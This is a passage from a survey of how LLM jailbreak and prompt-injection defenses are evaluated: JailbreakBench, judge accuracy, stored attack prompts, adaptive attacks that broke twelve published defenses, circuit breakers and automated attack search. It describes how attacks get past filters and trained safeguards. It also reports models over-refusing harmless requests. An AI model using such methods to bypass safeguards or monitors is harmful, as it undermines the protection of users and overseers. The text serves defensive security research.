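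The choice of requests affects the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack combines a handwritten prompt with a random search for a suffix. In their own tests on Llama 2 7B, it worked on all 50 of the AdvBench requests they used. In JailbreakBench, it worked on all 18 requests from AdvBench but on only 85% of the 55 new ones. The same judge scored both groups, so the new requests seem to be harder, though with only 18 AdvBench requests, chance may explain some of the difference.

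Each harmful request has a harmless twin on the same topic. One harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and its twin is for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. JailbreakBench includes the twins to catch defenses that achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. The maintainers flag any model or defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

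This rule catches only extreme cases. Llama 2 7B, without any added defense, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests yet was still well within the limit. Vicuna 13B, an open model that rarely refuses anything, refused 9%. Chao and colleagues call the test a simple sanity check and recommend standard benchmarks for measuring how useful a defended model remains.

They also fix each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. The model always chooses the most probable next token and stops after 150 tokens, compared with 512 in HarmBench. Attackers may not change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer. They can otherwise use any method and prompts of any length.

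AutoAttack has a fixed budget, but JailbreakBench only records how many queries and tokens an attack used. GCG used 256,000 queries for each request, trying 512 candidate prompts in each of 500 rounds. The random-search attack needed an average of two queries for Vicuna. That average excludes the work of writing the attack's prompt and finding its starting suffix, so the real difference in effort is smaller.

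These rules make results comparable within JailbreakBench, but not with HarmBench. GCG's ASR on Llama 2 7B was 32.5% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. JailbreakBench's lengthy system prompt, which tells Llama 2 to avoid harmful answers, may also have lowered them.

### Choosing a judge

Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 answers. Jailbreak prompts produced 200 of these, and the other 100 came from XS-Test, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Three experts labeled the jailbreak answers. They agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority decided the rest.

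| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless answers marked as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with custom instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Search for set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

The error rates imply that 110 of the 300 answers were harmful. Llama 3 therefore made 28 mistakes and GPT-4 made 29, a difference too small to matter. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 because, like HarmBench's judge, it is an open model that stays the same.

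HarmBench's judge had agreed with people on 93.2% of HarmBench's own labeled answers, but it agreed on only 78.3% here, partly because it wrongly flagged many of the XS-Test examples. Jailbreak tests consist of harmful requests, so this weakness should matter less in the judge's normal use.

A later comparison favored HarmBench's judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on 400 labeled answers. HarmBench's judge agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time. JailbreakBench's had the lowest F1 score of the six, at 81.2%. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the successful jailbreaks and most of the answers it flags are successful. Mu gave JailbreakBench's instructions to a newer model instead of Llama 3 70B, so the result applies to the instructions and not to the leaderboard's actual judge.

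On a second set of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's method marked 85 as successful jailbreaks. People had labeled 30 of those 85 as failures, and the method missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel out, the method's ASR would be about 26%, not far from the true 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were false. The ASR can therefore look reasonable when the judge's decisions about individual prompts are poor, which matters if researchers want to reuse those prompts.

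JailbreakBench, like HarmBench, bars researchers from using the judge while they develop an attack, and it applies the same rule to defenses. The maintainers can't enforce the rule because the judge's instructions are public, but they may check the answers by hand and flag any attack with many false successes.

### Stored prompts

HarmBench published its attack prompts, and JailbreakBench requires every submission to include them so that the result can be reproduced, according to its website. The maintainers store the prompts with the model's answers, the judge's decisions and the number of queries. Outsiders can then look for mistakes or rescore the old answers with a better judge. Stored prompts also save computing time, since GCG may need 256,000 queries to find a prompt that anyone can then replay with a single query.

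Stored prompts become less effective as companies update their models. GCG prompts prepared on Vicuna initially jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 47% of the requests. After Chao and colleagues released the prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them.

The store also includes AIM, once the most popular template on a website where people shared handwritten jailbreaks. It worked on 90% of the requests for Vicuna but on none for the other three models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, later compared AIM with asking plainly, using five attempts per request. On JailbreakBench's requests, AIM succeeded on 2% for GPT-3.5 and 0% for GPT-4o, while asking plainly succeeded on 46% and 7%. A low ASR for AIM on a recent model therefore probably means that the model has learned to recognize the template, and it may be lower than the ASR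 for asking plainly.

Chao and colleagues also hope that developers will train their models on the stored prompts to make them safer. This may well work, but the prompts would then be much less useful as a test, because a model could learn to refuse them without becoming robust to anything else.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and mention JailbreakBench's submission rule. Their benchmark, which appeared in October 2026, is the finished version of the AILuminate draft. They warn that developers can train against open prompts and optimize against open judges, which would improve scores without improving robustness. They therefore publish their methods, the general types of attack and the judge's error rates, but share the prompts, attack code and judge's instructions only with approved reviewers.

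In their first results, from eight open models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. JailbreakBench's harmless twins couldn't reveal this, because they are asked without a jailbreak.

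Only approved reviewers can check such attacks for errors, but a benchmark could publish old prompts for inspection and keep new ones hidden for testing. A hidden prompt is still fixed, though, and it may fail against a defense for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

### The perplexity filter

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. It is low for ordinary sentences and high for random strings. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is too high, so it should be good at stopping GCG's gibberish suffixes.

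Chao and colleagues tested the filter along with four other defenses that work on the prompt:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each at random, and goes by how the model responds to most of them.
- Erase-and-Check deletes up to 20 tokens, a few more each time, and has a safety classifier check every shortened version.
- Synonym substitution replaces each word with a synonym 5% of the time.
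- The last defense deletes words that aren't in an English dictionary.

The defenses SmoothLLM and synonym substitution use randomness, which would have made them ineligible for RobustBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna for stored prompts from four attacks.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AIM | Random search | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
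| Perplexity filter | 3% | 69% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 55% | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Synonym substitution | 11% | 22% | 17% | 2% | 22% |
| Erase-and-Check | 17% | 0% | 1% | 24% | 24% |
| Dictionary check | 18% | 61% | 89% | 91% | 91% |

The filter lowered GCG's ASR from 80% to 3%, but the random-search attack's only from 89% to 88%. It had no effect on PAIR or AIM, whose prompts are in ordinary language. Judged by the strongest attack, the filter leaves Vicuna no less vulnerable and ranks fourth among the five defenses, whereas a suite that contained only GCG would have ranked it first.

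The random-search attack also adds a strange suffix, but most of its prompt is readable text, which probably keeps the perplexity below the filter's limit. The filter lowered the attack's ASR somewhat more on Llama 2 7B, from 90% to 73%. The suffix may matter more on that model, since the attack needed 25 queries on average instead of two.

R2D2 had the same weakness in HarmBench, where it stopped GCG but not attacks in ordinary language. In both cases, a few varied attacks were enough to expose the problem, and nobody had to design an attack against the perplexity filter. Stored prompts can therefore show with little effort that a defense fails, as long as they come from different kinds of attack and readers look at the strongest attack.

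### What replayed prompts can't show

A good result against stored prompts is much harder to interpret. Chao and colleagues write that a proper evaluation of these defenses should rely on adaptive attacks, and that prompts prepared on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. Yet every figure in their comparison of defenses comes from such prompts, an approach they call "possibly the simplest type of evaluation".

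Carlini had criticized DEEPSEC for using the same method. Chao and colleagues are more careful, because they present their figures as a starting point and publish the defenses' code so that others can design the stronger attacks that are still needed.

Synonym substitution, for example, changes about one word in 20, yet it lowered the random-search attack's ASR on Vicuna from 89% to 2%. Chao and colleagues find this surprisingly effective, but the result may only mean that the stored prompts depend on their exact wording. An attacker who knew about the defense could search for prompts that survive random substitutions, or submit the same prompt several times in the hope that one set of substitutions leaves the attack intact. Either approach might raise the ASR well above 2%, but the comparison tests neither. With SmoothLLM on Llama 2 7B, all four sets of stored prompts had an ASR of 0%, but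 this figure has the same weakness.

Another problem is that some of the improvement attributed to defenses on closed models may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models. With the perplexity filter, PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 17%, which is odd because the filter didn't affect PAIR on Vicuna and lowered its ASR on GPT-4 only from 34% to 30%. The other four defenses also lowered PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5, to between 2% and 21%. One possible explanation is that many of the PAIR prompts had stopped working on GPT-3.5 even without a defense, as the GCG prompts had. Replaying them on the undefended model on the same day would show whether this had happened, but Chao and colleagues report no such check for PAIR.

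Readers of the leaderboard could also mistake a replay for a direct attack. In a 2024 version, GCG's entry for Llama 2 7B with the perplexity filter is labeled as a white-box attack with 256,000 queries. The label describes how GCG found the prompts, apparently on Llama 2 without the filter. A white-box attack on the model and filter together would have searched for suffixes that also have low perplexity.

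JailbreakBench accepts adaptive attacks but cannot ensure that anyone runs them. RobustML had the same problem with image defenses, and RobustBench solved it by running AutoAttack on every entry. If nobody runs an adaptive attack against a defense on JailbreakBench, its scores come only from replayed prompts. That is a weaker minimum test than HarmBench's fixed set of attacks, many of which adapt to the target.

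Leaving the attack open avoids implying that one standard attack is enough, but the benchmark still needs a good default. For defenses such as SmoothLLM, a useful default might run several attacks directly against the complete system and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. This wouldn't replace an adaptive attack, but it would be a more demanding test than a replay.

### JailbreakBench in 2025 and 2026

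The JailbreakBench website still describes the benchmark as version 0 and has separate leaderboards for open and closed models. The software that Chao and colleagues describe in 2024 supports four models: Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have long since replaced all four. The list of requests has seen more use. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows about 30,000 downloads and a last update in September 2024.

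Researchers have mostly used parts of JailbreakBench instead of submitting to the leaderboard's complete test. Two months after the first release, Chao and colleagues listed ten works that had already used parts of the benchmark. Six papers had used the requests, two the stored prompts and one the judge's instructions. The tenth work was Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model.

Luo and Han used the 100 requests in 2026 to test 19 attacks and 15 defenses, but they chose HarmBench's judge and let most models write up to 2,048 tokens. They also set the attacker's budget, which JailbreakBench leaves open. Similar attacks each got the same number of queries per request, between 5 and 80 depending on the group, which is fairer than comparing an attack that had one try with another that had 80. A request counted as broken if any attempt or variant succeeded, which comes close to AutoAttack's worst-case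 scoring. They found no single defense that was best against every attack. Their ASRs are not comparable with the leaderboard's, although both use the same requests.

The same is true of many papers that report a result "on JailbreakBench". *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense. Its reported ASR of 88% comes from JailbreakBench's requests, but with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4o as the target. The paper warns that two ASRs are comparable only if the requests, model, judge and procedure all match.

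Fang and colleagues also developed an alternative to storing prompts, in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak and write a program that carries out the attack. This takes 28 minutes on average. They reproduced 30 attacks, all from papers that had reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The reproduced ASR was on average only 0.26 points above the published one, but individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the typical error was 5.7 points.

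Many of these programs can write new prompts for each new model, so they should age more slowly than stored prompts, but age still matters. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, ASRs ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. AIM and TAP, both from 2023, never succeeded. A suite of such older attacks would have made GPT-5.1 look almost immune. The system doesn't yet test defenses, so it can't replace JailbreakBench's defense testing, which HarmBench lacks.

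*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, has a much larger collection of prompts than JailbreakBench, with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and more than a million harmless ones. Each entry contains the prompt, its source, the tactic and a label for whether it is a jailbreak attempt. JailbreakBench also records the model's answer and whether the judge considered the attack successful. Without that information, a defense could block hundreds of thousands of prompts that would have failed anyway, and the data wouldn't show it.

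Some designers of new defenses follow Chao and colleagues' advice and add an adaptive test. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defense that checks a prompt's structure and meaning, comes with fixed inputs for a JailbreakBench test and for a separate adaptive attack. Publishing both makes the results easier to check. But the adaptive prompts are tailored to this defense, so replaying them against another one would repeat the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in image papers.

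## Defenses that passed fixed tests and failed adaptive ones

Chao and colleagues had warned that replayed prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how far below the true value that bound can be. They bypassed all 12 of the published language model defenses they attacked, most with an ASR above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero. The researchers, including Tramèr, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, and the paper was on the program of USENIX Security 2026.

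It is harder to establish whether fixed suites cause researchers to test badly, and whether adaptive attacks could do the suites' job.

### The twelve defenses and their attackers

Only two of the 12 defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are for prompt injection, in which the attacker isn't the user. Someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a calendar entry, to make it do something the user never asked for. The defenses work in four ways:

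- **Changing the prompt.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- **Training the model.** Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all use examples of attacks or harmful text in training.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that look for attacks.
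- **Keeping a secret.** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs an agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as before.

The original tests in the 12 papers varied. MetaSecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents with ready-made injections. At least one paper had gone beyond fixed prompts. Data Sentinel's designers had run GCG and some adaptive attacks of their own, and reported that it missed almost nothing.

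Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense.

| Attacker | Targets | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | RPO | GCG's published procedure |
| A language model trained by reinforcement learning | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 32 sessions of five attempts per request, used to train the attacker |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | The eight defenses tested on AgentDojo | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
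| People | Prompt injection defenses on AgentDojo | More than 500 participants, 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes |

On HarmBench, the trained attacker had an attack success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. GCG reached 96% against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the trained attacker made the model perform a different task from the one assigned with more than 80% accuracy, about as high as without the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, since an attacker that learns from an automated score can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defense.

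The search attack's results are the easiest to compare because eight defenses were tested against it on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows its ASR next to that of the benchmark's fixed template. Utility measures how well the agent still does its ordinary work. The upper rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last two show Llama 3.3 70B with and without the MetaSecAlign modification.

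| Defense | Fixed template | Search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini) | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| None (Llama) | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

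MetaSecAlign's designers trained it against template injections. It lowered the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. PIGuard resisted best, though it cut the agent's utility almost in half. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the filters might lose some of this apparent robustness if they were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

Later papers tend to leave out such exceptions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new ways of detecting injections, reports the result as an ASR above 90% against all twelve defenses. However, the ASR against PIGuard never exceeded 71%, and the search attack's ASR on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81% depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the figures for GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

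They also left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed against them, because the text can't change the plan. These defenses work only for some tasks, but leaving them out means the 12 failures aren't an estimate of how many defenses in general would fail.

### People and automated attackers

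Nasr and colleagues report that participants in the competition beat every challenge. The paper's tables contain a few success rates of 0.0%, which fits that claim only if so few submissions succeeded that the rate rounded to zero. Participants submitted 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They didn't attack either of the jailbreak defenses.

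At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues call all these attacks adaptive, but some use more knowledge of the defense than others. On Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the fixed template had an attack success rate of 23%. The search attack reached 76% without any information about MELON, by adjusting to the agent's responses, and 95% when it had the paper and the code. Only the last version is adaptive in Athalye and colleagues' sense. The trained attacker is a mixed case, since it runs automatically but received the methods section of each defense's paper.

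In the MELON experiment, an automated attack with no knowledge of the defense accounted for most of the increase in attack success over the fixed template. A standard attack that adjusts itself could therefore expose many of the failures that stored prompts miss, even if people would find more.

### Re-tests in 2026

Other researchers have since found similar gaps, though not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares AgentDojo's fixed injections with automated attacks whose text is revised based on the defended agent's behavior. It reports the highest ASR for each defense, averaged across defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this average rose from 21.7% under the fixed attacks to 41.8% under the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest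 defenses against the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks raised the ASR against them to as much as 50%.

The paper proposes its own defense, which looks better if the older ones do badly. But the failures it reports are, if anything, less severe than those reported by Nasr and colleagues. The models and attacks differ, so this doesn't mean the defenses have become stronger.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defense setups with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker, a program built around a language model, tried to extract secrets and changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held used ordinary code to check each answer before it reached the user. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That is encouraging for systems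 with a few known secrets, but ordinary code can't recognize every harmful answer in the same way, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreak defenses.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are the best example for jailbreaks, because several groups attacked them under different conditions. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the weakness of R2D2, which had learned to resist one kind of attack. They changed what happens inside the model when it starts to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, rather than training it to recognize attacks.

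Their main version minimizes a sum of two losses during training:

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖g − g′‖

Here h and h′ are vectors of internal values that the original and modified models compute for the same harmful text, and g and g′ are the corresponding vectors for harmless text. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first loss pushes the modified model's values for harmful text away from the original ones until they are unrelated, after which the model usually produces nonsense. The second loss keeps its values for harmless text close to the original ones. During training, the weight c₁ falls to half its starting value, while c₂ rises from zero to that same value.

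Zou and colleagues tested the resulting model on HarmBench's requests with attacks they described as unseen. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's ASR fell from 44.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%. They also tested attacks from outside HarmBench. When the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's answer, the ASR fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. When the attacker had the weights and replaced the prompt's words with arbitrary numbers, called embeddings, that no real text could produce, it fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. The evaluation was broader than most, and the model lost almost none of its usefulness.

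But Zou and colleagues had designed none of these attacks specifically to defeat circuit breakers. They almost certainly knew that an attack could be tailored to a defense, because one of them, Andriushchenko, had broken R2D2 with a customized prompt only two months earlier.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding test within weeks. They doubted the original result because earlier work suggested that an attack with so much freedom should always succeed. They kept the original code, judge and threat model and didn't tune any settings, but they changed the optimization method and starting point. The ASR on Llama 3 8B rose from 9.6% to 52%. It reached 100% when they also collected 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. They checked 20 answers by hand and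 found that the judge had wrongly marked one as harmful, but other answers to that request were harmful.

An attacker can use embeddings only on a model whose weights are public, and Zou and colleagues had already called this threat model unrealistically strong. The test still matters because it showed that the earlier attack, which had a 9.6% success rate, was too weak, as PGD had been on many image classifiers. That low rate had made circuit breakers seem able to survive even an extreme attack.

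### Which part of the gap comes from conversation?

Li and colleagues had experienced testers attack the same Llama 3 8B model through a chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try each request independently. They succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, while six automated attacks with worst-case scoring succeeded on 8.3%. The 51.7% is probably conservative, because GPT-4o also checked the testers' successes and rejected about 12% of those that human reviewers had approved.

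Two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the testers couldn't see. But every automated attack had to succeed with a single message, while the testers could hold a conversation and change how randomly the model chose its words. Zou and colleagues explicitly limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so the testers' results don't contradict it.

Across the four defenses in the study, 91.6% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message. If the same share applies to circuit breakers, the testers broke only about 4% of the requests with one message, fewer than the automated attacks did. On these figures, the entire 43-point gap depended on multi-message conversations. People limited to one message might have done better than this, because they would have used different tactics. Li and colleagues suggest testing this in future work, and caution against reading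 their figures as a direct comparison between people and machines.

The later result by Nasr and colleagues better distinguishes between the two explanations. Their trained attacker sent single messages, revised them after each answer, and reached a 100% success rate.

| Attack on circuit breakers | What the attacker could do | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, original test | See the weights, send one message | 2.5% |
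| Six automated attacks together, Li and colleagues | One message; two attacks used the weights | 8.3% |
| Testers, Li and colleagues | Hold a conversation, without the weights | 51.7% |
| Embeddings, original test | Replace the prompt with arbitrary numbers | 9.6% |
| Embeddings, Schwinn and Geisler | The same | 100% |
| Trained attacker, Nasr and colleagues | Send one message at a time, see output probabilities | 100% |

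Conversations can explain why the testers did better than the six automated attacks, but not why the trained attacker did. Its advantage came from a stronger search and knowledge of the defense. Its score also included the verdict of HarmBench's own judge, which HarmBench's rules forbid. The hand checks make it unlikely that using the judge explains much of the difference, but the 100% isn't strictly a HarmBench result.

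The designers of circuit breakers cooperated with these re-tests. They shared their code and trained models with Schwinn and Geisler and helped with the evaluation. Gray Swan AI, where Zou and several colleagues had done the work, let Li and colleagues attack Cygnet, its closed model that combines circuit breakers with other methods. The original paper had reported an ASR of 0% on Cygnet for every attack that used an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues reached 70.4%, though the system prompt may have been different. Circuit breakers have since become a common target for new attacks, including the automated one in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026).

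### Do fixed suites encourage weak testing?

These failures suggest an argument against standard suites themselves. Running a suite takes less work than designing new attacks, so researchers run the suite instead. Reviewers accept the result, which removes the incentive to do more. Researchers then tune their defenses to the suite, and a good score gradually stops being informative. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

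Li and colleagues write that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and suggest this is why most designers of defenses use only automated ones. But an attack that adjusts to its target isn't always expensive. When the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. Someone still has to build the attack and pay for the language model that writes the prompts, but after that the extra cost per defense is moderate.

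The claim about reviewers has less support. Reviewers accepted defenses that later failed at two leading venues, circuit breakers at NeurIPS in 2024 and MELON at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Nasr and colleagues call the reuse of fixed prompts common practice and cite eight works as examples, including MELON. Some are company reports, such as xAI's description of its Grok 4 model, which don't go through ordinary peer review. Nobody has shown that reviewers accepted these papers because of a benchmark score, and we can't tell from a list of examples how often reviewers ask for more evidence.

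There are also signs that evaluation norms are becoming stricter. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks and rebuilds a defense that monitors a model's internal activations. It calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims and tests the rebuilt defense against an adaptive attack.

Researchers tune defenses to known attacks. RPO's designers optimized its text against a collection of them, and the makers of three of the four filters trained their detectors on known jailbreaks and injections. Zou and colleagues used stored attacks on HarmBench's development requests to choose the settings for circuit breakers. HarmBench allows this, and it is much milder than training against the attacks, but it means the suite influenced the design even of a defense meant to be independent of any attack.

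The last part of the argument is only partly right. MetaSecAlign's 5% was useless as an estimate of its ASR under a stronger attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template had an ASR of 0% with every defense and with no defense, so the test couldn't have distinguished a perfect defense from a worthless one. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same template indicated fairly well which defenses were weakest. It succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, which showed that Spotlighting added almost no protection. The two defenses that stopped the template completely, PIGuard and MELON, also had the lowest ASRs under the search attack, although MELON's was only one percentage point below the next lowest.

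Li and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They ran the same six attacks on three open defenses and found ASRs of 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. The testers reached 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9%, which ranked the defenses in the same order. Three defenses are too few to establish a rule, and Cygnet may be an exception, since it had the best automated scores but was broken more often than circuit breakers alone. Still, a fixed test may rank defenses fairly well even when its ASRs are far too low. Nasr and colleagues go too far when they write that defenses with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. In their own AgentDojo table, the defense that best resisted the search attack had a near-zero score.

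It is even less clear that suites caused the weak testing. Image researchers commonly used weak tests before AutoAttack, and jailbreak researchers had no shared test before HarmBench. If the standard suites were removed, defense designers would probably go back to choosing their own weaker tests rather than all designing adaptive attacks.

### What adaptive tests can't replace

A fixed suite lets researchers reject a bad defense with little effort, as they could have rejected Spotlighting using the template. It also makes comparisons possible. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results for the 12 defenses aren't generally comparable, since they followed each original paper's procedure and chose a different attack where it seemed useful. The figures in the AgentDojo table are easier to compare because the scenarios and the search attack stayed the same.

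The results of adaptive tests depend heavily on who carries them out. The designers of image defenses had run adaptive tests that missed weaknesses Tramèr and colleagues later found, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. In the human competition, the three people who tried every scenario got quite different results. If a defense survives an adaptive attack, readers can't easily tell whether the defense was strong or the attacker was unskilled.

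*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary tests, not yet peer-reviewed, of a defense that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate (ASR) was 4.2% at first and 2.6% under an adaptive attack. The defense may well be robust, because a limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. But the lower ASR is hard to interpret, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the original attack and should do at least as well. With only three repetitions, the decrease may be due to chance, or the adaptive attack may have been weaker.

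Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat. Li and colleagues used a changing group of testers with differing skill levels, and Nasr and colleagues found that the results of their search varied considerably between runs. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, but replaying them against a new defense is another fixed test.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (February 2025) predicted that independent re-tests of language model defenses would become rare. Researchers had broken more than 50 image defenses with adaptive attacks, but language models cost so much more to attack that many people would lack the money or the incentive. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) adds that the problems are less clearly defined than they were for images, which makes it harder to agree on what counts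 as a successful attack.

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defenses eight months later, so the prediction was too pessimistic about whether anyone would do it. But their group included staff from three of the largest AI companies, and they deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. A university group with a new defense can't count on getting such a thorough test. Nasr and colleagues advise such researchers to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, and to publish it in a form that others can easily attack.

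## Attacks found by automated search, from AutoAE to Claudini

Researchers who can't find a skilled team to attack their defense might still be able to run a program that searches for an attack. Everyone could use the same search procedure, but it would produce different attacks for different defenses. This might combine the consistency of AutoAttack, whose four attacks have fixed settings, with some of the strength of an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Other researchers tried, first on image classifiers and later on language models, and had more success than that claim would suggest.

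### Searching over the parts of an attack

Experts build many adaptive attacks from the same techniques. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) collects these techniques in a program called Adaptive AutoAttack, which looks for the best combination for a given defense. The program needs the defense's code but not its training data. A separate attack from 2022 has almost the same name.

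The program chooses one of eight attack algorithms, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, and its settings. It also chooses a loss, which matters because Tramèr and colleagues had needed nine losses to break the thirteen defenses they studied. It can also change the copy of the network on which it computes the attack, by deleting a layer or by using a smooth approximation of a layer when it calculates the gradient. Pictures made on the changed copy count only if they also fool the original defense.

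The program first runs Auto-PGD on the possible modified copies of the network and keeps the copy on which the attack works best. It then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. It retests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and the winner becomes the first attack. The program repeats the search on the images that this attack failed to break, usually until it has three attacks.

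Yao and colleagues compared the search with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. To make the comparison fair, they gave AutoAttack smooth approximations for defenses that have no usable gradient. The search lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack on ten defenses and performed about the same on the rest. The table shows four of the 24. The perturbation limit was 4/255 for k-winners-take-all and about 8/255 for the others.

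| Defense | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, search | Hours, AutoAttack | Hours, search and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.51% | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training with random rotation of the picture | 49.53% | 41.99% | 4.3 | 22.7 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| The same, with more time per picture | 64.91% | 17.70% | 2.6 | 63.8 |
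| Detector by Stutz and colleagues (2020) | 77.64% | 39.54% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% | 1.7 | 14.4 |

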